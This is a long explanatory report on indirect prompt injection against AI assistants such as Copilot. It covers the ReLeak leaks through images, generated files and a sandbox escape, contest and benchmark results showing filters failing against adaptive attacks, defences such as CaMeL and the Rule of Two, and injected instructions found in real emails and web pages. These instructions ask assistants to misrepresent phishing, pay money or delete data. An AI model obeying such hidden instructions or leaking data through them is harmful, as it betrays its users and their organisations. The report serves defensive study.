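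Copilot can write and run short Python programs, for instance to analyse a table. It runs them in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave. Cato got past this restriction, so a program that Copilot ran could send data directly to an outside server. PromptArmor had reported the escape from Cowork's sandbox that June. The two products may not share a sandbox, but Microsoft had promised customers isolation in both.

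Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, Microsoft's tools for making custom agents, can also use the code interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

The image leak, like EchoLeak, could have left the stolen data in the company's own web logs, in a request to Bing. The other two, like ShadowLeak, would have left nothing in those logs. An investigator might still find the link in the generated file, in OneDrive or SharePoint. The sandbox leak might have left only the attacker's email and whatever Microsoft had logged.

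Cato's researchers found these weaknesses by directing other AI agents, which wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next test. Aim studied Copilot by hand for about three months before it found EchoLeak. If agents shorten that work, Microsoft will probably receive more reports like this one, and criminals could use the same approach.

### Three repairs in two months

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft repaired the code sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing image on 15 November. It made all three repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Each repair took less time than EchoLeak's, which took about five months.

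Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw, CVE-2026-78501, as critical, though its score of 8.6, raised from 7.4, is only "high" on the CVSS scale. For some flaws, a CVSS score rises by the same amount when the scorer stops assuming that the victim has to act. Zero-click leaks are hard to score on this point, because the employee has to ask Copilot something but would have done so anyway. The higher score seems fairer. The entries for the other two flaws, CVE-2026-124115 and CVE-2026-124132, were still only reserved when Cato published, so the public register had no details of them.

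Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. The subheading of Faisal's article attributes a similar statement to Microsoft, but the body attributes it only to Cato. The difference matters because Microsoft's servers were involved in all three leaks, so Microsoft could look for signs of an attack that Cato could not see.

The table compares the 2026 leaks for which we know both how the injected prompt got in and how the data got out. It gives the shortest and longest possible time for each ReLeak repair because the dates of Cato's individual reports are not known.

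| Leak | Entry | Exit | Clicks needed | Days to repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork messages | A skill the user uploaded | An image in a message to the user | None after the upload | No repair reported | None reported |
| Cowork sandbox | Code in a skill the user uploaded | A request that got past the sandbox | None after the upload | 56 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | A link to a Microsoft site | An image fetched through Bing | One | Patched in June; days not known | None reported |
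| ReLeak, image | An unread email | An image fetched through Bing | None | 87 to 109 | None known |
| ReLeak, file | An unread email | A link in a file that Copilot generated | None | 83 to 105 | None known |
| ReLeak, code | An unread email | A program in Copilot's sandbox | None | 28 to 50 | None known |

### New exits or an old confusion

Faisal gives two explanations for ReLeak. The first is that Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, and each new ability created another way for data to leak. The second comes from Cato, which says Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Bing Chat already had this problem in 2023.

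Most of the exits support the first explanation. Bing Chat did not save Word documents to a company's SharePoint site, so Microsoft could not have closed that exit in 2023. Cowork's messages show that a new feature can leak data even when it works as designed. If this explanation is right, leaks should become rarer once Microsoft stops adding features and repairs the existing ones. Meanwhile, a company could protect itself by waiting a year before turning on a new feature.

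The Bing leak is harder to attribute to new features, because displayed images were the oldest route for leaking data. A company that had avoided every new feature would still have been exposed. Microsoft restricted displayed images in Bing Chat in 2023, repaired EchoLeak in May 2025 and patched SearchLeak in June 2026, but it had to make another repair that November.

The second explanation accounts for why, in ReLeak and both Cowork attacks, the assistant acted on material an outsider had written. If Copilot had treated the email only as information, the attacker could not have used any of the three exits, and Microsoft could have made one repair instead of three. But no vendor has managed that repair, and it would not have prevented CoSnitch, where the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request. It also would not have stopped the program in the Cowork skill, which got past the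 sandbox without having to manipulate a model.

The number of leaks is weak evidence for either explanation, because it also depends on how hard people look for them. Copilot is widely used, and several security companies now study it, one of them with AI agents. Researchers might have found more leaks in 2026 even if Copilot were no easier to attack than before.

The deeper cause is that Copilot confuses data with instructions, so an attacker who can send an email can extract data through almost any output route that Microsoft adds. Closing these routes is still worthwhile. Administrators cannot retrain Copilot, but they may be able to decide whether it creates files, runs code or sends messages for employees who handle incident data. For each of these features, they need to know which servers will open or run what Copilot produces.

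## How defences changed, and how they perform in tests

Most vendor fixes closed a single route after a researcher had shown that it leaked data. Vendors and researchers have also worked on broader defences meant to stop attacks that nobody has reported yet. Some are designed to make the model resist injected instructions, or to filter them out before they reach it. Others block the routes by which data could leave, because the model will sometimes follow injected instructions anyway. The most ambitious defences involve redesigning the assistant to keep private data, text from strangers and outbound channels separate.

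### Microsoft's email contest

A model that reliably ignored injected instructions would be the best defence for its users, because it could still do everything they use it for, including reading strangers' mail, searching internal files and sending messages. A good filter would be almost as convenient, and a company could add it to an existing product.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, organised mainly by Microsoft researchers, that tested both ideas on a simulated email assistant. A pretend user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project. Each contestant wrote an email that was placed in the user's mailbox, and won if the assistant used its sending tool to email a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, retrieval had to select the contestant's email, and the message had to contain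 a profit forecast from someone else's email.

The contestants faced four defences, separately and combined. Spotlighting means marking all outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a classifier that checks the wording of the email. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, to detect whether its task has changed. For the fourth defence, the organisers asked a second language model, the "judge", to flag injections. Contestants knew which defence they were up against and learned how far each email had got, but they never saw the assistant's answer.

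Over two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people submitted 461,640 emails. In the first round, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded completely. The detectors missed about 180,000 emails, but only 4% of those made the assistant use its sending tool, compared with 19% of the emails they caught. Wording forceful enough to make the model act was also easier to recognise, which is probably the best argument for filters.

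The 1% figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because it counts every failed attempt by people who were still practising. An attacker needs only one success, so the number of teams that eventually got through and the time they took matter more. The table gives first-round results. The first column of figures covers the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, the better defended of the contest's two models. The last column comes from a later test on emails that had made the assistant use its tool.

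| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average attempts before a team's first success | Working attacks it detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% to 68%, depending on version |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not given | Does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% to 95%, depending on the model it used |
| Language-model judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | Not given | 99.8% for the detectors together |

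The classifier most like the ones companies buy did worst. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that genuine emails are full of instructions, and many successful attacks read like a colleague asking for a favour. The judge did much better but costs more to run because a language model has to process every email twice. The organisers found GPT-4o-mini hardest to attack when it summarised two emails instead of ten. They suspect that long inputs make its training to put the user's instructions first less effective.

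For the second round, the organisers improved the detectors and blocked emails that resembled earlier attacks. No one then beat the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. However, contestants only had to send a fixed message, not steal the forecast, and the round lasted five weeks. Because the organisers made several changes at once, they could not tell which had helped.

Filters can also block genuine emails. The organisers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test emails. At 2%, a company that receives 10,000 genuine emails a day would hold back 200. Abdelnabi and colleagues think future detectors should check whether an instruction is addressed to the user or to the assistant, and whether the action fits what the user requested.

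After the contest, the organisers tried its attacks on other models. They counted an attack as successful if it triggered the sending tool, even if a detector would have caught it. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, had failed less than 5% of the time in older tests but failed 32% of the time here. The organisers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks in the style of the successful ones, with no chance to learn from failures. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The larger models resisted better, but attackers can now produce varied emails without hundreds of human contestants.

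### What happens when attackers adapt

Meta SecAlign's results illustrate a general problem with testing. Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. Several of the researchers were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original publications had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

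Researchers tested 12 defences with adapted attacks, using automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and try again, as well as a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test, but failed against more than 95% of the adapted ones. Meta SecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors also failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On the same cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

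Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search method had access to a detector's confidence about each attempt. LLMail-Inject's contestants had less feedback, which may partly explain why the full set of defences held out in its second round. But an outsider who buys the same product can study it for months, as Aim Security did with Copilot.

Nasr and colleagues found detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks and called them "a useful—but limited—component" of a larger defence. A buyer should give little weight to a near-zero attack success rate unless the testers tried hard to defeat that particular defence. Even then, the test cannot prove that the defence is secure.

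### Scores for current models

OpenAI has since trained its models against an attacker that adapts. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had passed nearly everything in the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, also called GPT-Red, to find attacks, and used those attacks to train its other models.

In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that indirect attacks succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that robustness had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate had fallen from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also dropped an older test for connectors because recent models had saturated it.

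Not every model in the family shares this improvement. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. Its failure rate was therefore nearly 14 times Astra's. A company that routes its mail to a different model to save money should check that model's score.

Earlier research on image recognition gives good reason to take OpenAI's method seriously. Nasr and colleagues noted that training against a fixed set of attacks had failed in that field, while generating new attacks during training had produced real robustness. But that robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's internal injection test also relies on GPT-Red, so the 99.79% figure may overstate the model's robustness. An attacker with a different style might succeed more often than GPT-Red.

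Anthropic has published separate attack success rates for the different settings in which an agent works. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 never succeeded in a coding test. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In June, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

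Outside tests offer the most useful comparison for Google's models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a benchmark listing from May 2026, gives attack success rates of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. All five models in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* failed every case. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise rate, but the result still matters to a company about to put an agent in a busy channel.

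Google has since released Gemini 4. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which includes data theft from office workflows, is the only known benchmark in which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from finding such attacks. Still, the claim implies that the model resisted the attacks in the other benchmarks PromptArmor knew of.

These percentages are most useful for comparing models within one test. They are not directly comparable between vendors, because the attacks and tasks differ. TechRepublic points out that they do not measure the chance of a real breach.

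### What a 1% failure rate means for a mailbox

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 hostile emails to a company, the company's AI assistant reads them all, and each email has a 1% chance of making the assistant follow the attacker's instructions. On average, ten will succeed. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, so at least one is practically certain to succeed.

At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, the average falls to about two successes, but the attacker still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts.

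The calculation assumes that each email's outcome is independent of the others, which is often untrue. An average success rate of 1% might arise because one wording in 100 nearly always works and the others never do. An attacker who picked one wording at random and sent it 1,000 times would then have a 99% chance of failing completely and a 1% chance of succeeding almost every time, although the average would still be ten successes. An attacker who varied the wording would be much more likely to succeed at least once, and one who could learn from each failure would do better still.

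Against Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the success rate to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that rate, so some of the test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

Following an instruction is also not the same as leaking data, because a company can still block the routes out.

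### Closing the exits

Microsoft set out its overall approach in July 2025, seven weeks after Aim published EchoLeak. It distinguished defences that work most of the time, such as Spotlighting and Prompt Shield, from rules that ordinary software applies every time. One such rule stops Copilot from displaying images from outside servers, however persuasive an email is. Microsoft also uses access permissions and sensitivity labels to keep some documents out of Copilot's reach, and asks for the user's consent before certain actions.

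Combining filters with fixed rules is sound because filters reduce the number of injections that succeed, and the rules limit what the remaining ones can do. But attackers can still leak data through a rule's exceptions. EchoLeak had already got past four of Copilot's protections, and the image leaks of 2026 again went through Microsoft's own servers, which the rule allowed.

OpenAI tried to avoid that weakness with its January 2026 rule, which checks the exact address against an independent crawler's index of the public web. Suppose an agent tries to open a newspaper article about a merger. The article's address is in the index, so the agent can open it. If an injected instruction makes the agent add a client's name to the end of that address, the new address is not in the index, and the agent cannot open it automatically.

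This works only if the crawler is independent of users' data. OpenAI says it has no access to their conversations or accounts, so a secret cannot enter the index from there. A site's reputation no longer matters, so an agent can open a stranger's blog post if the crawler has seen it, but an address the crawler hasn't seen needs a check even on a famous site.

The rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through the URLs it requests. OpenAI says the rule does not make a page trustworthy or keep injected instructions out of it. It will also interfere with legitimate work, because a supplier's order page or a newly created document is unlikely to be in a public index.

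OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings can teach people to click through them without thinking, and gives this as one reason for not using a strict list of trusted sites. According to Blockchain News, a later version of OpenAI's defence shows the user exactly what information the agent would send and blocks the action unless the user confirms it. People can judge this information more easily than a long web address. The later version covers Deep Research, the agent targeted in Radware's ShadowLeak attack.

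### The price of approval

Human approval can stop leaks that address checks would miss, such as a customer's file pasted into an ordinary reply. A reviewer who knows the customer may notice that the assistant has included something it shouldn't. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these replies, the ten successful emails in the earlier example would lead to one leak on average.

Approval takes time, though. If a support desk sends 600 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes five hours a day. Checking replies overnight requires a night shift. Reviewers may also become less careful after approving hundreds of harmless replies. Zenity found that many Cursor users had switched approval off because it was exhausting.

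Companies can reserve human review for riskier replies, such as those that draw on an internal file, go to a new recipient or contain an unfamiliar link. A reply that contains only a delivery date from the customer's own order hardly needs checking. The reviewer should see the recipient's address and the full text, which Copilot Cowork's activity log did not show. Skipping review of routine actions reintroduces some risk, since an attacker may find an action that counts as routine, as Cowork's messages to its own user did.

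### Separating data, strangers and exits

Designers who try to keep these things apart allow for the possibility that no model will ever resist every injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took that view in December 2025 and advised companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of hoping for a complete fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

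GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79%, but a failure rate of 0.21% still gives a persistent attacker good odds, so the score does not refute his view. A new architecture such as ASIDE may yet show that he is too pessimistic, but companies have to decide now what to connect to their mailboxes.

In October 2025, Meta proposed a rule for that decision, called the Agents Rule of Two. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within one session: processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

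The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers agents that change something without sending data out, like the Salesforce assistant that Zenity manipulated into altering customers' email addresses. An administrator can apply it with no knowledge of machine learning. The rule also allows an agent's permissions to change as it works, so an agent might search the public web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

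Willison welcomed the rule but objected that two of the properties can be enough to do harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change records may damage those records even if it never sees anything private. Meta then changed its label for combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk". The rule is also hard to satisfy in practice. An assistant that answers customer email needs all three properties for almost every message, so following the rule would mean having people review its work.

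### CaMeL: a plan the email cannot change

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed a way to keep all three properties in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models and ordinary software.

Suppose an employee tells an assistant, "Send Priya the delivery date from the supplier's latest email." One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the date, look up Priya's address in the company directory, and send her the date. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. The software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before sending anything, it checks a policy on which information may go to whom.

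If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to send the company's contracts to an outsider, the assistant does not send them, because the model that reads the instruction cannot open files or send mail, and the program has no step for doing so. The email can still cause a wrong answer, for instance by giving a false date.

CaMeL is named after capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy problem. It uses ordinary software, rather than a language model, to track which data each action may use. Its security guarantee depends on policies that someone has to write, but doesn't require either of its language models to recognise an attack.

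Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, up from 67% for an earlier version, while an undefended system completed 84%. The seven-point drop is small for such a strong guarantee, although CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model input and output.

A buyer can learn more from which tasks CaMeL fails than from its average score. CaMeL does poorly when the next step depends on what an outsider's text says. If an employee asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email, the model that writes the program cannot plan the steps because it cannot see the list. Other tasks failed because that model did not know what format a tool's results would take. The policies can also block legitimate actions until the user approves them, which brings back the problem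 of tired reviewers.

Security investigations contain many tasks of the kind that CaMeL fails to complete. For example, an analyst opens a suspicious email, finds a server name in it, searches the logs for that server and decides from the results which account to examine next. Each step depends on text that the attacker may have written. A security team could write fixed programs for its most common investigations, but it would still need analysts for the unusual ones.

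### A security agent with these controls

Suppose a furniture retailer's security team wants an agent to handle suspicious emails that employees report. The agent reads each email, looks up related alerts, updates a ticket, posts to the team's chat channel and tells the employee the result. It has all three of Meta's properties, and attackers write much of what it reads.

The team starts with a model that scores well in tests and adds an injection detector. The team uses the detector's warnings to send emails to an analyst sooner, rather than to block them. Phishing emails normally tell the reader to do something, so a strict detector would block most of the mailbox and leave the agent little to do.

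Next, the team splits the work between two models. One reads the reported email, with no tools and no access to the incident file, and can return only a verdict from a short list. Ordinary software uses the verdict to choose the reply to the employee. The other model reads the alerts and the incident file and drafts the ticket note and the chat post, but never receives the email. Alerts can contain attackers' text too, so the team restricts what this model's output can reach.

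| Control | Leak it prevents | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply templates | Incident details in the reply to the employee | Explaining what was wrong with this email, or answering a follow-up question |
| Fixed recipients | A message to an address the attacker supplied | Thanking outsiders who report an email, or warning the supplier whose account sent it |
| Internal notes by default | Investigation notes in a customer's portal or inbox | Updating a customer overnight, when nobody can approve a public reply |
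| No link previews | An automatic request to a server named in a chat post | Showing colleagues the title and picture of a linked article |
| Secrets removed before the model reads them | Passwords and keys in anything the agent writes | Testing whether an exposed password still works |

Suppose an attacker gets an instruction into an alert, telling the agent to reveal which accounts the team is investigating. The model follows it and puts the names in its ticket note. The note is internal, so the attacker doesn't see it. The model also writes the names into a web address in its chat post. Previews are off, so no server requests the address, but an analyst might still click it. The team can prevent that by having the software remove any link that doesn't lead to the team's ticketing system. Analysts would then have to copy a suspicious address from the ticket to examine it.

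Removing secrets would not have helped here. Software can recognise many passwords and keys by their form and replace each with the same label wherever it appears, so the agent can still tell when one key is in two places. But account names and sentences like "we will disable both at 18:00" are ordinary words, with no special form to recognise. The agent needs some of this information to write a useful note, so the team has to protect it by controlling where the note goes.

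The fixed templates are probably the easiest of these restrictions to accept, because most employees want to know whether the email was dangerous and whether they need to do anything, and a template can cover both. Losing the freedom to choose recipients will be harder for the team, because warning a supplier quickly can stop an attack from spreading. The team could let the agent draft the warning and have an analyst enter the address and send it.

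The controls do little to protect the first model's verdict on a reported email. An instruction injected into the email could still make the model classify a phishing message as safe, and the employee who correctly reported it would then receive a templated reply saying it was harmless. The team can limit the damage by letting the agent close a report only if the email also passes a separate check, and by having an analyst reread a random sample of closed reports each week. These measures reduce the time the agent saves.

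## Whether criminals have used these leaks

Researchers produced the leaks described so far, mostly with test accounts and invented data. Their demonstrations prove that outsiders could have taken data. None of the sources consulted up to early December 2026 confirms that a criminal stole a real organisation's data by injecting instructions into its chat, ticketing or email assistant, but security companies have found injected instructions in real emails and on live web pages.

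The security company Forcepoint demonstrated an attack on an email summariser in a laboratory, using synthetic data and a throwaway Microsoft account. Such a test can show what an assistant does with hidden text, but not whether criminals send any. For Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani collected ten live web pages containing instructions for AI systems. Those pages prove that people publish such text, but Sewani names no assistant that obeyed it and no victim. Confirming a theft would require evidence that an assistant followed the instructions and that private data reached an outsider as a result.

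### Instructions found in real email

The largest count comes from Microsoft. Touil reported in *Microsoft* (2026), an article for the email news site SMTPedia, that Microsoft Defender caught almost 10,000 attempts at prompt injection by email in four weeks and now quarantines such messages as phishing. The count works out to about 350 attempts a day across all the organisations whose mail Defender checks.

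The total doesn't show how many of the emails came from criminals and how many from researchers testing the filter, or whether any would have worked. It also leaves out whatever Defender missed. An attack worded like an ordinary request is hard to detect, as Microsoft's injection contest showed, so the count may include many crude attempts and few careful ones.

Barracuda, which sells email security, examined one phishing campaign more closely. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. Its password-protected attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. The email also contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to present it as legitimate or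 urgent in its summary, so that a recipient who had overlooked the email would go back and open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no assistant that followed the instructions.

The attacker in this campaign wanted to use the assistant to persuade its user, much as PromptArmor made Slack AI show an employee a phishing link. This kind of attack doesn't need to send private data out through the assistant's answer, so restrictions on images and link previews would not stop it.

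The campaign also matters to security teams that use an agent to judge reported emails. If an employee reported the message as suspicious, the agent would have to decide whether it was legitimate after reading hidden text claiming that it was. Barracuda described an attack on the employee's assistant, not on a security agent.

Barracuda's other examples included an invoice email with instructions to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to the assistant's summary, and a fake maintenance request meant to make a support bot reveal its configuration. The fake request did seek private information through a support channel, but Mascellino names no company where it worked.

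*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes more invoice fraud from that month. On 22 October, Sublime Security, another email security company, observed emails that demanded about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target organisation and usually wrote to its financial controller. The emails also contained invisible instructions for agents that summarise mail or act on it. The fraud could succeed without any AI, because a controller who believed the visible message might pay. A company that lost money this way would therefore have trouble telling whether an assistant had contributed.

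KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that injected instructions can get past an assistant's safeguards and compromise data in the inbox. KnowBe4 sells protection for email and AI agents, so, like Barracuda and Sublime, it gains customers if companies take the threat seriously. That is a reason to check whether a report describes an attempt or an actual loss of data, though not to doubt that the emails exist.

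### What people hide on web pages

Web pages are easier to study than email because anyone can collect them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Google first looked for phrases common in injected instructions, then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by purpose, and then had people check the results. Most initial matches were harmless, because articles explaining prompt injection contain the same phrases.

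Among the remaining pages, Google found many pranks, such as hidden instructions for an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business, add context to a summary or stay away. One page sent AI readers to a second page that never finished loading. Only a few pages contained attempts to steal data, and the methods were simple. The example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

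Google's search found 32% more malicious pages in the archive for February 2026 than in the one for November 2025. But Google did not say how many it found in either month, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The search also missed most social media, pages behind a login and any instruction with unusual wording. It did not cover private mailboxes, which an attacker can reach without publishing anything.

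In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers were "actively" weaponising the method. It described 12 cases from its own monitoring and gave percentages for a larger collection of pages, without stating how many. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%.

For the second figure, Palo Alto Networks graded each page by the harm it would cause if an AI system obeyed it, because the company had little information about which attempts worked. One "critical" page contained a hidden instruction for AI systems to delete their database, which could do damage only if an assistant with access to a database read the page and followed the instruction. Another critical case was a visible notice at the bottom of a personal website, requesting sensitive company information.

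In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for any AI system checking advertisements. The page contained 24 attempts to get the ad approved. The seller evidently expected an automated reviewer and put some effort into deceiving it, which makes the case hard to dismiss as a prank. But Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

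Forcepoint's ten pages included attempts to obtain a payment, delete files and steal an API key. One page, which asked AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, also appears in Palo Alto Networks' list, so the two samples overlap. Sewani took the exact amount and the step-by-step instructions as signs that the page was ready for use in an attack. But Google saw pages with destructive instructions as mostly pranks or experiments, and a prankster could also have written the payment page. The page that asked for an API key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the secret that players look for in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of one.

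Zscaler, which also sells security products, documented two campaigns that look more clearly criminal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings to make agents more likely to find them.

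In the email and web cases with the clearest criminal purpose, the attackers mostly wanted a payment, a click or an approval. This makes sense because a fraudster can spend a payment immediately but has to search a stolen mailbox for something valuable. Google also attributes the lack of advanced attacks to criminals deciding that prompt injection wasn't worth the effort, since it was difficult and AI systems were too unreliable to carry out their instructions. Google expects this to change as assistants become more capable and criminals use AI agents to do more of the work. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were already developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

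### What "no evidence of exploitation" can mean

When vendors and researchers disclose a flaw, they often say they have no evidence that anyone exploited it. How reassuring this is depends on who looked and what records they had. If a vendor kept complete records and searched them for the specific trace an attack would leave, finding nothing is fairly strong evidence that no attack happened. A researcher who knows of no victims has usually seen only the test accounts. A vulnerability database entry that lists no known exploitation may mean only that nobody has reported an attack.

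Vendors rarely say how they searched, so customers can't tell whether "no evidence" means that staff examined six months of requests or that no customer had complained. A customer can reasonably ask which records the vendor searched, what period those records covered and what the vendor looked for.

Some leaks are also much easier to search for than others. In EchoLeak, a Teams service forwarded the stolen data to an outside server. Microsoft could have searched that service's records for unfamiliar servers and for web addresses containing text from mailboxes. A leak through a support ticket involves neither, so somebody has to read the reply to notice that it contains another customer's details.

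A customer's own network logs cannot show whether a leak like ShadowLeak, or one through a Slack link preview, has occurred, because the request never crosses the customer's network.

Evidence also disappears over time. Atlassian repaired RovoBlast in July 2026, eight months after the first report, and the public learned of the flaw in August. If Atlassian or a customer kept records for 90 days, those records would by then have reached back only to early May. Records from the first six months after the report would be gone, and so would any from before it, when an attacker might have known of the flaw and Atlassian did not.

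Investigators could also attribute a theft to the wrong cause. If an assistant leaked a password, the intruder would probably use it to log in, and investigators might conclude that an employee had fallen for an ordinary phishing email.

No victims are known, and widespread theft through assistants would probably have produced at least one public case. Researchers have been publishing these leaks since 2023, several companies now look for injected text, and criminals who steal a lot of data often reveal it by demanding a ransom or offering it for sale. But a few careful thefts aimed at particular companies could easily have gone unnoticed.

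### The records an investigator needs

To establish whether an assistant leaked data, an investigator has to trace the attacker's text into the model and the private data out of it. This requires four records, which different organisations may hold.

| Record | What it establishes | Who is likely to hold it | How it can mislead or disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrieved item | The attacker's text reached the model | The assistant's vendor; the original may still be in the mailbox, channel or ticket | The attacker edits or deletes the original |
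| The user's question | When the assistant retrieved the item, and whose access it used | The vendor, perhaps with a copy for administrators | An automatic task may have no question, only a trigger |
| The assistant's output | Whether the model obeyed, and which data it wrote | The vendor, or the place where the assistant posted | The screen shows a picture or a short link and hides the full address |
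| The outgoing request or message | Whether the data left, and where it went | Whoever runs the machine that sent it | The log has expired or omits the full address |

Suppose a shipping company learns in June that its email assistant had a zero-click image leak until May. The company searches its mailboxes and finds an email from 3 March with hidden instructions, so somebody tried to attack it. The vendor's records show that on 9 March an accountant asked the assistant which suppliers were waiting for payment. To answer, the assistant copied both the email and a list of unpaid invoices into the model's input, so the model received the attacker's instructions together with private data.

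The saved output contains an image address with the names of three suppliers and the amounts owed, so the model followed the injected instructions. The data stayed on the accountant's computer if the browser's content security policy blocked the image, but reached the attacker if a server allowed by the policy forwarded the request. Without a log of that request, the company cannot prove a leak but would be wise to assume one.

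Most of this evidence has to come from the vendor, and products differ in what they keep. An assistant's citations can't replace a list of retrieved items, since Slack AI left the attacker's message out of its citation in 2024. Slack has promised records showing who asked its AI systems what. Those would cover the question, but a company would still need the other three pieces of evidence. It also needs the output exactly as the model wrote it, because a screenshot of the accountant's answer would show at most a broken image.

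A full record of what an assistant read and wrote is a second copy of the company's private messages, including any passwords in them, and would be useful to an intruder. The company can restrict access to a few investigators and delete the record after a fixed period. For a security agent, that period should cover the months that often pass between the first report of a flaw and its publication.

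Investigators should also be careful about using an AI assistant to search these records, because the records still contain the attacker's instructions. Palo Alto Networks took a similar precaution by opening its article on injected web pages with a request that AI agents not follow the examples. An investigator's assistant should have no way to send messages or open web addresses while it reads the evidence.
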